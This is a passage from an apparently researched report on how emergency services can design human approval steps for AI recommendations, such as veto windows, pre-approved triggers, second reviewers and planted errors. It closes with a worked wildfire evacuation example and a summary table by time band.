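| H | Harm from carrying out a wrong one | 100 |
| r | Share of right recommendations that she refuses | 0.02 |
| B | Loss from refusing a right one | 50 |
| d | Harm from each minute's delay to a right one | 1 |
| t | Minutes the review takes | To be found |

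When the software is wrong, the gate prevents harm if the reviewer notices, which is worth p·c·H on average. When the software is right, she either refuses, which loses B, or approves after a delay of t minutes. The gate therefore helps if

p·c·H > (1 − p)·[r·B + (1 − r)·d·t]

With these values, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 0.95 × (1 + 0.98t), so the review must take less than about 1.7 minutes.

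| Change to the starting values | Longest review worth doing |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 minutes |
| Software wrong 2% of the time | About 1 second |
| Software wrong 2% of the time, and reviewer refuses only 1% of right recommendations | 32 seconds |
| Software wrong 2% of the time, but each mistake does 2.5 times the harm | 1.6 minutes |
| Reviewer stops only 25% of wrong recommendations | 19 seconds |
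| Software wrong 2% of the time, and reviewer stops 25% | None |

The case for an approval gate weakens quickly as the software becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 2 percent, the reviewer stops one wrong recommendation in every 100 she sees, which prevents 100 units of harm. She also refuses about two right ones, which causes 98 units. That leaves a net benefit of only 2 units to offset any harm from delay. The public is still better off with more accurate software, since fewer mistakes reach them with or without a gate.

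The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot if developers have already fixed the obvious ones. Catch rates are often already low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44 percent of planted errors, from 29 percent of the smallest to 55 percent of the largest. They also disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings. With those two rates and the other starting values, a gate would do more harm than good even if the experts answered instantly.

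The experts often noticed an error but left their rating unchanged. At an approval gate, doubting a recommendation has no effect unless the person acts on the doubt, so a service should estimate c from refusals, not doubts.

People can wrongly reject a recommendation for reasons other than careful checking. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants followed the AI less often and did worse because of it. They replaced advice they knew to be 85 percent accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25 percent of the time.

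*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the decision to use a tool should depend more on the burden of checking its output than on how often it is wrong. In an emergency, much of that burden is delay. If a dispatcher can check a recommendation by asking one question, requiring the dispatcher's approval may be worthwhile even when the software is fairly accurate.

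The formula treats every minute of delay as equally harmful. This is roughly true of a cardiac arrest but not of an evacuation, where a delay may do little harm until the road is about to close. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) allows for this by defining the value of a decision as its expected quality minus a penalty for waiting that can rise at any rate. It also includes the chance that the person never answers.

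### Pre-approval with trigger points

Pre-approval can work even when there are less than 10 seconds to act, because the person has already decided. Most of the effort goes into choosing the trigger. Larsen, Dennison and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating dynamic wildfire evacuation trigger buffers using the 2003 Cedar Fire*, used a computer model that calculates how fast a fire would cross each 30-metre square of land, given the wind, slope and vegetation. The model works outwards from the houses to find every place from which a fire could reach them within a set time, such as an hour. The trigger for residents to leave is the fire crossing the edge of that area.

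The test case was a neighbourhood near San Diego with about 160 homes and one road out. The Cedar Fire reached it at around 6 a.m. The one-hour boundary extended up to 126 metres beyond the fire's position at around 5 a.m., and the three-hour boundary up to 1,400 metres beyond its position at 3 a.m. Residents would therefore have had slightly more time than planned.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one fire, and the check was not fully independent. The researchers had no recorded fire positions between 3 and 6 a.m., so they filled the gap with a second model that uses the same fire-spread equations. The wind forecast was also poor, giving 45 to 55 kilometres an hour for 3 a.m. when the two weather stations used for comparison measured 27 and 14.5. Overestimating the wind moves the trigger outwards, which is safer than underestimating it, since an underestimate would have left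 residents without enough time.

Because a lookout can't see a boundary drawn on a computer map, *Using reverse geocoding* (Li, Cova and Dennison, 2017) identifies prominent landmarks near it and calculates how much warning each would give. When *Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance* (Fryer, Dennison and Cova) modelled triggers for fire crews, the time the crews needed to get out had the largest effect on the size of the boundary, so the fire model may not be the most important part to improve. The time residents need depends on traffic, which *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models* (Li, Cova and Dennison, 2019) combines with the fire forecast.

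Pre-approval fails when the emergency differs from the one people planned for. The plan may order an evacuation when fire reaches a ridge, but embers may start a fire below the ridge first. The order may also send residents towards a road that closed that morning.

### A reversible first step

For some actions, a service can take the first step immediately and cancel it later, such as sending an ambulance while the dispatcher is still questioning the caller. The dispatcher's check takes as long as before, but it doesn't delay the ambulance.

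The formula gives a rough limit on the harm a cancelled start may cause. With the starting values and a one-minute review, delaying right recommendations causes about 0.93 units of harm per recommendation. The reviewer refuses 4.4 percent of all recommendations, right and wrong. If an early start removes the whole delay, it is worthwhile as long as starting and cancelling causes less than about 21 units of harm, a fifth of the harm from carrying out a wrong action.

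This favours using the design for ambulances that can turn round. If dispatchers in Copenhagen had obeyed every alert, they would have sent about 28 extra responses for each extra cardiac arrest recognised, but they could have cut many of these short by asking another question and cancelling. A caller's transfer to a nurse line can't be reversed in a similar way if nobody follows up on the call.

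The first step can be immediate if somebody has pre-approved it. Otherwise it needs its own quick, less careful approval. The design fails if nobody is responsible for cancelling the step, or if people keep taking small steps to avoid a decision. Scerri and colleagues ran software assistants that managed meetings for a research group, and one assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each delay was reasonable and did little harm by itself, but together they were worse than one long postponement. An ambulance service could keep a patient waiting in a similar way by repeatedly sending the nearest vehicle and then diverting it to somebody else.

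### A veto window

A veto window helps when failing to act would usually be worse than acting wrongly.

The meeting assistants caused problems both when they waited for an answer and when they acted without one. At first, an assistant that needed its user's decision waited indefinitely, leaving colleagues in the meeting room with no answer. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted by itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied in time.

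In the later version, the software weighed the harm from waiting against the risk of acting wrongly, and chose a sequence of steps. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and only then act on its own. The group used the assistants for more than six months, and Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants consistently made sensible choices about when to hand over a decision. Mistakes about meetings do less harm than mistakes in emergencies, but the sequence suits emergencies too, because a service can take a minor step that gains time before the chance to decide runs out.

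Reading even a short message and clicking takes up most of a 10-second window, which leaves almost no time for judgement. Even a long window is useless if the person doesn't know it is open, as happened to the Patriot crew that shot down an American jet. The alert should therefore be hard to miss. The person should also have a button to start the action early, so that if she agrees at once, nobody has to wait for the window to close.

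An unused veto looks the same in the records whether the person agreed or wasn't looking. To know how many actions someone reviewed, a service has to record whether that person opened each message.

### A second person

Two reviewers who each stop half of the wrong recommendations would together stop 75 percent if their mistakes were independent and either could refuse alone. They would also refuse almost twice as many right ones, about 4 percent instead of 2. With the starting values, and if both people review at the same time for one minute, the second person is worth adding only if the pair stops more than about 68 percent of the wrong recommendations.

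People who do the same task in the same conditions often make the same mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51 percent of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority view of several students made this worse, because if most people are wrong about an image, adding more people makes the majority view more likely to be wrong.

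An approval gate can avoid majority votes by letting either person refuse, but the second person helps less when both make the same mistakes. A second dispatcher who reads the same summary on the same screen will probably miss the same omission. She is much more useful if she has her own information, as the colleagues of the officer who sent Hawaii's false alert did. Her check may take only seconds if she already knows the situation, but it will take minutes if she has to be briefed first.

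### Recording one's own judgement first

Another way to keep a person's judgement separate from the software's is to have her decide before she sees the recommendation. The idea comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting a quick, automatic response so that the person thinks about the problem.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. The simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

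| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, but people who had no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them.

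Later results are mixed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had not yet seen it judged more accurately than people who had. Seeing correct advice first had no significant advantage in the larger experiment. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

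Experts who have already made up their minds may also pay less attention to good advice. Swaroop and colleagues draw this conclusion from *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, some of whom had to decide provisionally before they saw the AI's findings. In Swaroop and colleagues' own experiment, people under a timer who answered first took longer but were only slightly more accurate, at 76 percent compared with 74.

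On balance, asking people for their own judgment before showing them the software's recommendation makes them more independent of the software, but it's less certain that it makes them right more often. That independence has some value when human approval is meant to catch the software's mistakes. A dispatch centre could limit the extra work by using information the dispatcher already enters. If the software shows its nurse line prompt after she has typed a priority for the call, the centre has a record of both opinions.

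This design would be a mistake for cardiac arrest alerts because it would delay the alert until the dispatcher had made her own decision. The alert helps most when she hasn't yet thought of cardiac arrest.

### Questions about content

Hawaii's "Are you sure?" prompt checked only whether the officer meant to send an alert. A better question is one the person can't answer correctly without looking at the case.

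Hospitals have tested confirmation steps meant to stop doctors from ordering a treatment for the wrong patient, which is easy to do with two records open. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial in which one group of doctors saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open, and a control group had neither step. The researchers counted orders that a doctor placed, quickly withdrew and then placed for another patient. Typing the details reduced these near misses by 41 percent, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). The same article reports a 35 percent reduction when an emergency department introduced the typing step for eight weeks.

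This is some of the strongest evidence for any of the designs, because it comes from staff at work and includes a randomised trial. But it is about slips, in which the doctor knows the right answer and has opened the wrong record, and typing a patient's age doesn't help a doctor notice that a drug is unsuitable.

A nurse line prompt could require the dispatcher to choose "no chest pain", "chest pain" or "haven't asked" before she can accept it. This takes around 20 seconds if she still has to ask the caller, and only a few if she has already asked. "Haven't asked" must be easy to choose, because otherwise a hurried dispatcher will click "no chest pain" to close the box. The question must also change often enough, or depend enough on the case, that she can't answer it from habit. Even then, it covers only the dangers its designer thought of.

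### Stricter gates for a few cases

A service can check some recommendations more closely than others. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the software marks 200 as uncertain, including 40 of the wrong ones. One in five of the marked recommendations is then wrong, and with the other starting values unchanged, a review of up to almost 12 minutes would be worthwhile. Only one in 80 of the remaining 800 is wrong, so a gate for those would do more harm than good.

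If the reviewer checks only the marked recommendations and still stops half of the wrong ones among them, 30 mistakes get through, compared with 25 if she checks everything, but she has 80 percent fewer reviews to do. If giving each one more attention helps her stop more than 62.5 percent of the wrong ones she sees, fewer mistakes will get through than if she checked everything.

A stricter approval step has to change what the person must do, for example by requiring them to call the patient back. Displaying the software's confidence isn't enough to make people check more carefully. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a message with the AI's confidence to the explanation made no significant difference. The Swedish dispatchers also followed red and orange recommendations about equally often.

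The arrangement depends on the software marking cases where it may be wrong. *The Checking Problem* recommends asking vendors whether their software can do this, because pilot projects almost never report it. Mistakes that the software rates with high confidence will not be marked for checking, so somebody should also review a random sample of the unmarked cases. High stakes are easier to recognise than uncertainty. A centre can require a full check before it diverts any caller who is over 70 or has chest pain, whatever the software's confidence rating.

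Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the check to the person as well. In their experiment, participants who followed a lot of wrong advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the next ten. A centre could delay the recommendation for such people on difficult cases, although singling them out might cause resentment.

### Planted errors

The other designs are harder to maintain when mistakes are rare, because people who seldom find anything wrong stop looking carefully. Airport screeners have the same problem because they rarely see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat and learns immediately whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image.

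*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed almost 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9 percent of images. Screeners who found more planted threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through, so the scores are a useful measure of detection. However, the average success rate in the tests with real items was 79 percent, lower than the rate for planted threats, so the scores overstate how well screeners detect real items.

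One reason may be that some planted threats look artificial, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found visible flaws in about one image in six. But they estimated that removing the flaws that gave threats away would raise the share of threats that screeners miss only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

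Neither study tested whether planting threats makes screeners more alert. Epping and colleagues came closer in a field experiment with 290 users of a medical image-labelling platform. A third of the images came with feedback, and the researchers varied what share of these showed cancerous cells. The share among the remaining images was always 20 percent. When the share among the images with feedback rose from 20 to 50 percent, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

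Stopping more wrong recommendations isn't always worth the extra false refusals. Suppose, with the starting values and a one-minute review, that planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer stops from 50 to 60 percent but also double her false refusal rate from 2 to 4 percent. The gain is 0.5 units per recommendation and the loss is 0.93. The same change would be worthwhile if refusing a right recommendation took only a few minutes of a dispatcher's time, as with a nurse line prompt.

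It also takes many planted errors to assess one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison between people, and that decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, needed more. If 3 percent of prompts were planted errors, a dispatcher who saw 20 prompts a shift would need nearly 170 shifts to see 100 planted errors.

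Planting a wrong prompt in a live emergency call would be hard to justify, because checking it would take time from a real patient and the dispatcher might act on it. Recorded calls avoid both problems. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. Dispatchers who know they are in an exercise will probably check more carefully than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well they catch errors on real calls.

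### An evacuation with 15 minutes to spare, and with 2

Suppose that zone 4 contains 300 cars and has one road out, which carries five cars a minute, so clearing the zone takes an hour. An AI fire-spread model predicts that the fire will reach the first houses in 75 minutes and recommends an evacuation order, so the time budget is 15 minutes. The sheriff has delegated the order to the incident commander for this fire. The county has written the message in advance and can send it in one minute.

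The county has pre-approved an evacuation warning for this situation, so it goes out immediately. People who need more time can start to leave, and a deputy drives to the junction at the bottom of the road. Meanwhile the commander takes about a minute to mark on a map where she expects the fire to be in an hour, and she sees the forecast only after she has done so.

Next she radios a lookout to ask whether the fire is where the forecast put it and which way the wind is blowing on the ridge. Getting the answers takes five minutes, and she spends two more discussing them with her operations chief, who has been talking to crews on another channel. The order goes out nine minutes after the recommendation, with six minutes left. If the lookout had said the fire was still half a mile behind its forecast position, she could have kept the warning in place and asked for a new forecast.

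Now suppose the fire is forecast to arrive in only 62 minutes. The same check would send the order seven minutes late, and 35 cars would still be in the zone when the fire arrived. If 30 of 100 such forecasts were wrong and her check stopped half of those, she would prevent 15 needless evacuations, or 4,500 unnecessary car journeys. In the 70 cases where the forecast was right, the delay would leave a total of 2,450 cars in the zone. Even if she never refused a correct forecast, the check would be justified only if a needless journey were more than half as bad as being caught by the fire.

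With two minutes to spare, the county should use a veto window instead. The order goes out after one minute unless the commander stops it, which leaves a minute for sending. She has no time to investigate, but she can stop the order if she already knows something missing from the software's data, such as a burning tree that has just blocked the road. The alert should name the road, since sending 300 cars towards a blocked exit may be worse than sending no order. If she is busy on the radio, the order still goes out, as the sheriff decided when he approved the arrangement before the fire season.

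If the fire forecast is often wrong by 20 minutes, the 15 minutes to spare may not exist, and the county should calculate the time available from the fire's earliest plausible arrival. It can also start sooner by placing the trigger farther out, though this would cause more needless evacuations. It also has to send the message quickly. Los Angeles County's usual 20 to 30 minutes from decision to alert would have been too slow in both cases.

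### Designs by time band

| Design | Under 10 seconds | 10 seconds to 2 minutes | 2 to 30 minutes | Hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval with a trigger point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for foreseeable conditions | Long use by fire crews; evacuation model checked against one past fire |
| Reversible first step | Only if pre-approved | Yes | Yes | Seldom needed | Standard for ambulances; little testing with AI advice |
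| Veto window | No | For objections the person already has | Yes | Yes | Mostly from failures |
| Second person | No | If already informed | Yes | Yes | Shared mistakes can cancel the benefit |
| Own judgement first | No | If already recorded | Yes | Yes | Less reliance on wrong advice in most tests; little gain in overall accuracy |
| Question about content | No | One question | Several | Several | Randomised trial, but on slips and not on AI advice |
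| Stricter gate for a few cases | No | A short check | A full check | A full check | Depends on software that knows when it may be wrong |
| Planted errors | No gate to test | In exercises | In exercises | In exercises | Good for measuring alertness; less clear that they improve it |
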